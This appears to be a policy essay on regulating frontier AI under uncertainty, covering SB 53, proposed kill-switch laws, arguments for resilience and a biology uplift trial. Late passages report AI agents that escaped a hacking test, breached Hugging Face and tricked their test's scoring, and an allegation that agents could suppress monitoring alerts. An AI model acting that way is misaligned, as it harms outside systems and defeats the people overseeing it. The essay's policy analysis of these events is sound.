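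The legislator could answer that voting "no" requires no view about the probability of catastrophe, because the state should not interfere with people until someone gives it a good reason to. That position is coherent, but it depends on a principle about the burden of proof, which needs its own defense. Unreliable estimates do not by themselves favor either acting or waiting.

How much the estimates' unreliability matters also depends on what the rule costs. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' median is about one in 20,000 a year, roughly 200 times the break-even probability of the $100 million rule. A legislator who suspected them of overstating the risk a hundredfold could still vote for that rule. A rule with the same effect that cost $500 billion a year would break even at about one in 780. The AI experts' highest estimates justify the more expensive rule, but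 neither their median nor the superforecasters' does. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is powerful for very expensive rules, because the decision then depends on numbers that nobody can defend.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody knows how much a rule would reduce the risk, or whether it would reduce it at all. A rule that imposes little burden is still a bad one if it makes disaster more likely. This is a serious objection to limits on who may have powerful models, because such limits could leave defenders worse equipped. It is a weak objection to a duty to publish safety plans, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count transparency among the policies that help under any view of AI.

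### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make their fullest case against restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, which took time to spread because organizations had to change how they worked. They therefore think society has time to adapt. They consider the catastrophe that most worries safety advocates, an AI that deliberately works against its makers, a speculative risk, meaning that it may turn out to be zero and that further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the doubt. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because further observation would not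 remove most of the uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that lawmakers who do not know which kind of future to expect cannot simply compromise between the policies suited to each. Keeping a superintelligence under control might require a few closely watched companies to hold all the powerful models. But if the danger is that people will misuse ordinary AI, concentrating it in a few companies makes that danger worse, because one flaw in a widely used model exposes everybody who relies on it. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

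They therefore oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licenses to build powerful models and bans on releasing model weights. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can prevent most misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or from a criminal trying to steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff stop such attacks whoever wrote the message. They would rely on controls over dangerous materials and equipment to guard against biological weapons.

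They call this approach resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. The measures they would adopt now include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risk. Several of these resemble duties in the state frontier laws, so someone who accepts the whole essay could vote for a law like SB 53 and against a licensing bill.

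*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, rejects the comparison of AI with ordinary technologies but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may still be correct. It argues that the United States should not slow its own defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks.

The main weakness of resilience is that governments have not paid for it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Resilience requires many agencies and private bodies to cooperate, they explain, which the US federal government does badly, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. A rule that could pass this year and a defense that nobody has funded are not equally effective protections. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that nonproliferation would delay others by a few months at most, after which the missing defenses would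 matter even more. That is a good reason to fund the defenses, but it does not show that developers should have no duties in the meantime.

A loss of control can also begin before a product reaches the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models undergoing an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). That is evidence for resilience, but the monitoring worked only after the models were inside. A government can have both duties on the developer and defenses at the target, because they address different stages of the same event.

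Some critics add that concern about catastrophe distracts lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and invasions of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers one version of this argument, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. The paper finds no evidence that it does. It argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and that more investment could fund work on both present and future harms.

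### Who has to prove what

The case for waiting now depends largely on the claim that the state should leave people alone until it has a good reason to interfere. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this claim to forecasts in a footnote to their 2024 essay. They argue that advocates of restrictive policies must defend the high risk estimates they use to justify limits on freedom, including against the suspicion that those estimates are inflated. People who want no restriction don't have to prove that the risk is small.

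Frazier (2025) goes further in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, arguing that Congress should stop states from enforcing laws that treat even the smallest possibility of existential disaster as a reason for extreme precaution. He thinks that letting AI companies experiment is probably the best way to learn how to make AI less risky. His description of these state laws fits an argument like Pascal's mugging better than it fits laws that mostly require companies to publish and report information.

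Supporters of waiting also say that new rules are often redundant because existing law covers much of the harm. Hacking is a crime whether a person or a program does it, product liability and fraud law apply to AI companies, and sectors such as medicine and finance already have regulators. The federal government's National AI Policy Framework of March 2026 similarly emphasized demonstrable harms and existing agencies. But National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that by early May the same administration was considering whether to require government clearance before some releases, after previews of a new Anthropic model had raised fears of faster cyberattacks.

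The Hugging Face breach tests how far existing law reaches. By November 2026, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida all had inquiries that touched on it, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Officials apparently did not need a frontier law to open these inquiries. It is less clear whether they can establish fault. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who treat the agents as rogues may overlook the managers who designed the test, and so give the company a defense.

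Liability has a larger problem with catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit deters a $500 billion company no more from causing a $10 trillion disaster than from causing a $1 trillion one. Nobody would be left to sue if humanity went extinct. Insurance could make companies pay for risk in advance, but Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that insurers could price a risk that is hard to measure and has little history. He also notes that it can be hard to tell a fault in a model from a mistake by the business that deployed it.

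"Demonstrated harm" could mean a catastrophe that has happened, a smaller incident of the same kind, or a laboratory test showing that a model could cause a catastrophe. If only a past catastrophe counts, people the rule was meant to protect must be harmed before it can be adopted. The AI policy publication Transformer suggests an alternative that still requires evidence, the "if-then commitment", under which specified protections must follow if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. For example, a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons would need much stronger security. If the ability never appears, the developer pays only for planning and testing. Lawmakers who start drafting only after a test has found the ability might need another two years to pass a law, which could be too late.

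Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay offers a reasonable way to set the burden. They regard a government measure as more extraordinary, and therefore in need of stronger justification, when:

- it restricts people because of a harm that officials anticipate rather than one that has occurred, especially if less restrictive alternatives exist;
- it restricts companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it;
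- it bypasses the normal legislative process, for example by emergency decree.

A licensing scheme imposed by executive order would have all three features. A reporting duty debated and passed by a legislature may have the first two, but it restricts very little. The demand for proof is therefore a strong argument against burdensome limits that rest on a guess about probability, but a poor one against light duties, unless the person making it insists that a catastrophe must happen first.

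### The power to halt a model

Someone can be convinced that AI is dangerous and still not trust the government with discretion to shut models down. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that officials could abuse such discretion. He wants the law to set a clear threshold of catastrophic risk and to provide for review by a judge.

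Congress has considered bills that would let officials restrict or even nationalize AI models. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, the secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or disable a model. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further. It would require developers to give the Energy Department details of their frontier models before release, and would let the government nationalize a model if the department found disaster probable enough, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026).

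An official with that much discretion could punish a company for its politics or favor its rival. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to misuse the kill-switch power than to use it to stop an intrusion. He also fears that companies would comply with the rule and then stop competing on safety.

But officials already restrict AI without a frontier law. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1 after the government lifted them. Lieu called the government's use of an export law awkward, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). If a legislature refuses to define when the government may halt a model, officials have to look for that authority in laws written for other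 purposes, which may set looser conditions. Fear of abuse is therefore partly a reason to pass a narrow law.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would let a federal judge in Washington suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request. The judge would first have to find an imminent threat of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. No other federal official could suspend a model, which comes close to what Londoño asks for, although Anthropic wrote the bill and would have to obey it.

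These protections take time. Under the draft, an outside evaluator who finds an imminent threat has up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which must then take its evidence to the judge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions in one weekend. Congress could reduce the delay by letting officials suspend a model at once and requiring them to justify the order to a judge within days. Londoño's warning is a good reason to put such limits on a power to halt models, but it has almost no bearing on laws that only require disclosure and reporting.

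### Whether mistaken rules last

Comparing early precautions to a financial option assumes that legislatures can repeal a rule, so the comparison is weaker if they rarely do. Companies that have already paid to comply may come to favor a rule that burdens newcomers, and officials whose jobs depend on enforcing it have a reason to keep it. A legislator who expects a rule to stay in force after the evidence stops supporting it should count its costs over decades.

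Kapoor and Narayanan worry that government powers over AI will expand as well as last. If companies abroad or developers of open models catch up within months, a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities scarce will have to restrict more and more people. They ask advocates of these restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. As a precedent for lasting powers, they cite the expansion of FBI surveillance, which terrorist attacks with dynamite helped cause.

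In their other examples, by contrast, the government imposed or proposed broad restrictions that were later lifted or narrowed. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and proposed guaranteed government access to private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Congress later passed a version that applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime.

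Both sides of the argument cite drones. Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry, while Narayanan and Kapoor say that clear federal rules in 2016 led to rapid growth in registered drones and certified pilots. A few cases cannot show how often bad rules persist. That would require counting how many precautionary rules legislatures adopted on weak evidence and how many of those they later repealed.

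The absence of a rule can persist too. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, and that regulators have been slow to deal with the harms of social media. By the time the evidence is clear, an industry may have customers and investors who depend on its current practices. So the risk that a rule will become permanent is a reason to give a law an expiry date or a compulsory review, and to be especially careful with rules that create new powers, but it does not show that waiting is easier to reverse than acting.

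### Opponents and partial supporters since summer 2026

The damage from the Hugging Face breach fell far below the statutes' threshold for catastrophe, so someone waiting for a catastrophe can consistently keep waiting. The breach does, however, provide some evidence that a developer could lose control of its models outside a laboratory. Even how to describe it is disputed. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, while Alan Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, denied that the agent was running amok.

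Thierer remained opposed to the new bill. He said in July that the system had done what its operators directed it to do and had found security flaws in the process. He granted that the breach raised legitimate security concerns but did not think they justified a government kill switch. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, drew nearly the opposite lesson to the one safety advocates drew. Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with a leading commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the queries, so it switched to a Chinese model. Sacks argued that safety restrictions were putting American models at a disadvantage. His example shows that a crude safeguard can obstruct a defender, but the model's developer had designed that safeguard. ETV Bharat also reported his comments while the attacker's identity was still unknown.

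Frazier comes closest to rejecting frontier rules altogether, because he wants federal law to let companies deploy new models and to override precautionary state laws. He wrote in December 2025, before the incidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor also set out their position before the summer. In early September 2026 the list of main essays on their website, *At a glance*, included none about the breach.

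Londoño and Lorica, both writing in November, accept narrow rules. Londoño would allow a model to be halted under the conditions he sets out. Lorica, a technology writer, considers the chance of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers to regulate AI through existing law, sector by sector. He nevertheless supports security requirements for training, reporting of serious incidents with internal models, and access for independent testers, and says recent incidents have shown why AI companies must contain their systems better. He remains skeptical of a pause on AI systems that improve themselves, because nobody has defined self-improvement well enough to enforce a ban. He asks, for example, whether it would include a programmer using an AI assistant to speed up a training run.

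## The case for light rules that produce evidence

The best reason for a doubter such as Lorica to accept incident reporting is that it may show whether the doubt is justified. Such rules impose a small burden now so that lawmakers can later make a much larger decision with better evidence.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much it is likely to improve a later decision.

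Suppose a strict safety rule would cost $5 billion. If the risk of catastrophe is high, the rule averts $30 billion of expected loss, and if the risk is low, it averts nothing. A legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, so the rule's expected benefit is $3 billion. That is $2 billion less than the rule costs, so she votes against it.

Now suppose she could find out for certain whether the risk is high or low. One time in ten she would learn that it is high and adopt the strict rule, for a net gain of $25 billion. Otherwise she would leave the law alone and lose nothing. Perfect information is therefore worth $2.5 billion to her on average. No real reporting duty gives certainty, but one with a 20% chance of revealing the truth is worth a fifth as much, or $500 million. If its total cost is less than that, she should vote for it, even though she thinks the risk is probably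 low and opposes the strict rule.

Her colleagues may start from other probabilities:

| Chance that the risk is high | Decision on the strict rule without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Reject | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | Reject | $250 million | $50 million |
| 10% | Reject | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| 50% | Adopt | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
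| 90% | Adopt | $500 million | $100 million |

Legislators who start with estimates of 10% and 50% disagree about the strict rule but should be willing to pay the same amount for the reporting duty. The legislator at 10% already opposes the strict rule, so the duty could change her vote only by showing that the risk is high. The legislator at 50% supports the rule, and evidence that the risk is low would save the $5 billion. The duty is worth nothing to someone certain that catastrophe is impossible.

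The $500 million figure is probably too high. If the legislature has only an even chance of acting on a warning, the duty is worth half as much to the legislator at 10%, and the chance that a disaster comes before the warning reduces the value further. False alarms also reduce it. If a test always detects a high risk but also raises an alarm in half the cases where the risk is low, and she adopts the strict rule after every alarm, the test is worth $250 million to her, a tenth of the value of perfect information.

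### The California Report and its historical cases

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, make a similar case without the arithmetic. Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The report takes no position on any bill. It responds to the evidence dilemma with what it calls "evidence-generating policy", which includes public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

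People who doubt the risk of catastrophe can accept two points that Bommasani and colleagues make. The first is that evidence can include more than observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. The second is that policymakers should concentrate on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

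Companies disclosed little when disclosure was voluntary. A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on openness, and they averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduced those risks.

Two of the report's historical cases concern companies that knew more than they told the public. Tobacco companies' research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Both cases support requiring companies to disclose internal research more than they support limiting products. However, secrecy explains only part of the delay in acting on tobacco, because it continued after the Surgeon General's report.

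The report's internet example supports its argument less well. Researchers warned in 1976 that most operating systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that he meant only to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became steadily harder to fix. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early design choices persist, so governments should act while they can. But the warning had been public for twelve years before the attack, and more disclosure would not have produced anyone willing to act on it.

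Bommasani and colleagues cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as examples of rules that worked. Pesticide regulation comes closest to a rule that produces evidence, because officials re-evaluate approved products as the science develops. They acknowledge that drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, while nobody can opt out of the effects of a widely used AI system. A more serious weakness is that all six of the report's cases show either harm from weak rules or success from good ones. The report describes no disclosure rule that cost a lot and taught regulators nothing, so the cases cannot show how often that happens.

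The report calls its approach "trust but verify". Developers understand their models best, so the state lets them explain how they manage the risks, and outsiders then check what they say. The checks would come from whistleblowers, incident reports and independent evaluators with legal protection. The report warns that disclosure without such checks is "often insufficient".

Bommasani and 19 other scholars repeated the argument in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. In a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explained that policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it does not paralyze lawmakers. He would encourage companies to let outsiders test models before release and to publish the results, along with how much time and access the testers had. He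 would also give good-faith testers legal protection and have governments help scientists establish what they agree on.

Arvind Narayanan is one of the 20 authors, so the case for producing evidence evidently does not depend on trusting estimates of extinction risk.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's findings cite the working group's principles, and an analysis for the California Legislature describes the bill as "very light-touch". The duties below come from AGORA's copy of the law.

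A large frontier developer must first publish a safety framework. In it, the company explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds if they could, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

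The law lets each company decide what to put in these policies. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company that sets itself a low standard can therefore comply easily.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller developers must report basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outsiders took part. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

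Some risks arise before release, when only the company's own staff use a model. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

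- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is killed or hurt as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

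Every event on this list except deception involves harm that has already happened. The incident reports will therefore give little early warning, and will mostly provide evidence that already satisfies people who want to wait for demonstrated harm.

Employees may know about problems that never appear in a published document. The law forbids retaliation against covered employees who report serious risks, and requires an anonymous channel for reporting them. If an employee sues and shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

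The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a single fine is a weak deterrent. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

### What the first year produced

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In February, its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, thought it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Early that year, the state had not yet released its official incident reporting system and gave companies a contact address to use in the meantime.

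The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and 12 co-authors. They write that once-hypothetical risks are now "serious, documented concerns". Models have found and exploited unknown flaws in software, and have entered outside databases without permission. Singer and his co-authors call the law a critical first step, but say that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, build more capacity to evaluate models, and develop a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors. They consider several basic choices still open, including how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

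The Carnegie report is a well-informed account by people with a stake in the approach. Among its co-authors, Singer was a lead writer of the California Report and Cuéllar helped lead that project. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

The evidence grew during SB 53's first year, but SB 53 did not necessarily produce it. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the July breach public themselves, and it apparently did not count as a critical safety incident because nobody was hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law "sets a high bar" for reporting. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to recommend a new definition that would include such cases, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

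An investigation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, produced more information. He sued OpenAI on November 16 under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The figure counts reported losses of control, not cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that it has been open about its efforts to address it.

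If the complaint is right, investigators using ordinary legal powers uncovered a long series of events, most of which the incident duty did not cover. That only partly supports the critics who say existing law is enough, because the investigators came in after an attack on another company had drawn attention. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also complains that the full extent of the problem remains unknown "due to OpenAI's lack of transparency".

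The complaint also mentions agents inside OpenAI that could suppress monitoring alerts. This comes close to the law's description of deception, but it is reportable only if it shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first.

The public will learn little from the reports companies file. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and SB 53 requires no official summary of them before January 2027. The state will then publish only anonymous totals, so nobody outside government will know which models were involved, as Johnson (2025), a technology reporter at CalMatters, points out. The emergency office and the attorney general may pass individual reports to the Legislature. That access matters more to the value-of-information argument than public disclosure does, because legislators would decide on stricter rules.

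### Whether disclosure prevents anything

Critics who want stronger rules say that disclosure does not stop a dangerous release, and SB 53 gives no official the power to block one. A developer could publish an assessment reporting a serious risk and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed it.

The state also has trouble checking whether a published assessment is true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. On this point, SB 53 does much more to carry out the "trust" part of the California Report's principle than the "verify" part.

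California began to fill the gap on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on auditors. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register and rules on independence, and SB 813 sets up a voluntary, more demanding tier of state-approved verification organizations. Neither requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, is also concerned that evaluators have a conflict of interest because they work under contract to the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to report good news, which makes reassuring results less informative than alarming ones.

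Disclosure can prevent some harm directly. A company may fix a weakness to avoid having to describe it, and an employee with legal protection may speak up in time. But in the worked example, the reporting duty's entire $500 million value comes from the decision that follows. The critics are therefore right that disclosure prevents little harm by itself, and how much this matters depends on whether lawmakers can act between the warning and the disaster.

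Policymakers may have little time to act. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants strong rules, explains the timetable in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect on signing but needs two thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends. If-then commitments written into a statute would shorten the delay. A rule that produces evidence offers almost no protection against a sudden catastrophe with no earlier warning, so the case for acting now against that risk has to rest on the expected-cost test.

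### From light duties to heavy ones

Opponents of regulation also object to light rules. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, said that even SB 53 made companies spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). A supporter can answer that the rule is meant to find out, at little expense, whether a risk is real. The worry that light duties are the first step toward heavy ones is harder to answer.

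California has moved in that direction. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that outside audits, which SB 1047 had contained and SB 53 left out, could return under the next governor. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on November 18 Newsom published recommendations from state agencies and four outside experts that go much further. Under them, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, order shutdowns in an emergency and be able to cap recursive self-improvement. One of the experts was Alondra Nelson, a co-author of the *Science* article.

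According to Wiblin, companies would also have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, and the deadline for reporting most incidents would fall from 15 days to two. These are proposals for the Legislature. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the standards, verification, reporting and shutdown powers but did not mention the cap.

Opponents therefore correctly predicted a move toward heavier rules, but that counts against SB 53 only if the heavier rules can't be justified on their own. The case for wider reporting is strong, because the Hugging Face breach exposed a specific gap in the definition of an incident. Independent testing follows from the California Report's original principle. A cap on the computing power that companies may devote to automated AI research needs a different justification, because the incidents show that developers can lose control of agents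 but not how much the chance of catastrophe would rise if research sped up. Supporters have to defend the cap by precaution or expected cost, and a doubter can accept SB 53 as a way to learn without agreeing to the cap.

Suppose, in the worked example, there is a 25% chance that the reporting duty leads the legislature to adopt the strict rule without having learned anything. The strict rule loses $2 billion on average in that situation, so the expected loss is $500 million, which cancels the duty's entire value. A legislator at 10% who thinks this outcome is that likely should vote against even a free reporting duty, or insist on a clause that makes heavier rules depend on specified findings.

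### What would justify tightening or repeal

People who defend a rule as a way to learn ought to be able to name results that would lead them to relax it. The California Report names none in its eight principles. SB 53 requires an annual review, but only of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers. The findings in SB 53 say that more legislation may be needed if smaller developers become dangerous, but do not mention that the law itself might prove unnecessary.

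By their own argument, supporters would have reason to tighten the rules if independent trials showed that a model gives untrained people much more help toward a weapon than search engines do, or if outsiders kept discovering serious events that companies had not reported. Events in the summer of 2026 partly met the second condition, though the gap in the law's definition may explain the missing reports as well as concealment does.

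A clean record would be a reason to relax the rules, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose that, if the risk is high, each year of reporting has a 20% chance of revealing it. A legislator who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high should lower that estimate to about 3.5% after five years in which nothing turns up, and to about 1.2% after ten. After those ten years, another year of reports would be worth about $59 million to her instead of $500 million, and she should vote for repeal if it costs more than that. She should vote for repeal earlier if the reports contain only what companies would have published anyway.

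This calculation assumes that new models are no more dangerous than the ones already examined, and that the reports would reveal any trouble. SB 53 does not yet meet the second condition, because a company that loses control of a model without injuring anyone often does not have to report the incident.

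## Whether the evidence has settled how large the risk is

Incident reports are only one source of evidence on how large the risk is. Lawmakers already have laboratory tests, a controlled trial, the incidents of 2026, expert forecasts and theoretical arguments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the successor to the report that named the evidence dilemma, calls the evidence "uneven". Researchers have robust evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but they still rely on modeling, controlled laboratory studies and theory for dangers that may come with more capable models. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe mostly excludes AI-generated media but includes loss of control, for which the evidence is largely of the weaker kind. The report covers research published before December 2025, so it does not cover the Hugging Face breach.

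### Laboratory tests and the novice trial

Researchers usually assess a model's dangerous abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. Frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. But a high score doesn't show that an untrained person could use the model's answers in a laboratory.

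Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do the laboratory work itself. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Their five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind common in research. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

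Four of the 77 people who had AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

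The trial compared AI with the internet rather than with no help at all, so it measured what the California Report calls marginal risk. It is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They later calculated that it had a 73% chance of detecting an effect if AI tripled a novice's odds of completing the sequence, and only a 36% chance if AI doubled them.

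Before the trial, a legislator might have thought that AI was as likely to triple those odds as to leave them unchanged. The trial found no effect by the usual standard of significance, so she should lower her estimate of the chance of a tripling from 50% to about 22%. If she had instead thought a doubling was as likely as no change, she should lower her estimate of the chance of a doubling only to about 40%.

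The age of the models is another limitation. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. A legislator who relies on the trial in late 2026 is relying on evidence about models more than a year old. Participants had particular trouble assembling DNA because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues report that newer tools built for biology make far fewer such errors, so a repeat of the trial might have different results. They warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to notice when a model is wrong.

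The work was in some ways easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and used models without the filters that block dangerous requests. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), had representatives on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Agents that reached outside systems

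The Hugging Face breach is a different kind of evidence, because the models acted against a real company and nobody had asked them to. OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test would score them and to trick it.

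Safety researchers had long argued on theoretical grounds that a system trained to get high scores might get them in ways its designers never wanted. The agents' conduct fits that argument closely. Such theory can show how a failure might happen, and an incident can confirm that it does happen, but neither shows how likely a failure is to grow into a catastrophe.

The breach and the database intrusions that the Carnegie Endowment's report describes show that advanced models sometimes take unintended actions against real systems. Evading a developer's control, which is part of SB 53's definition, is no longer hypothetical.

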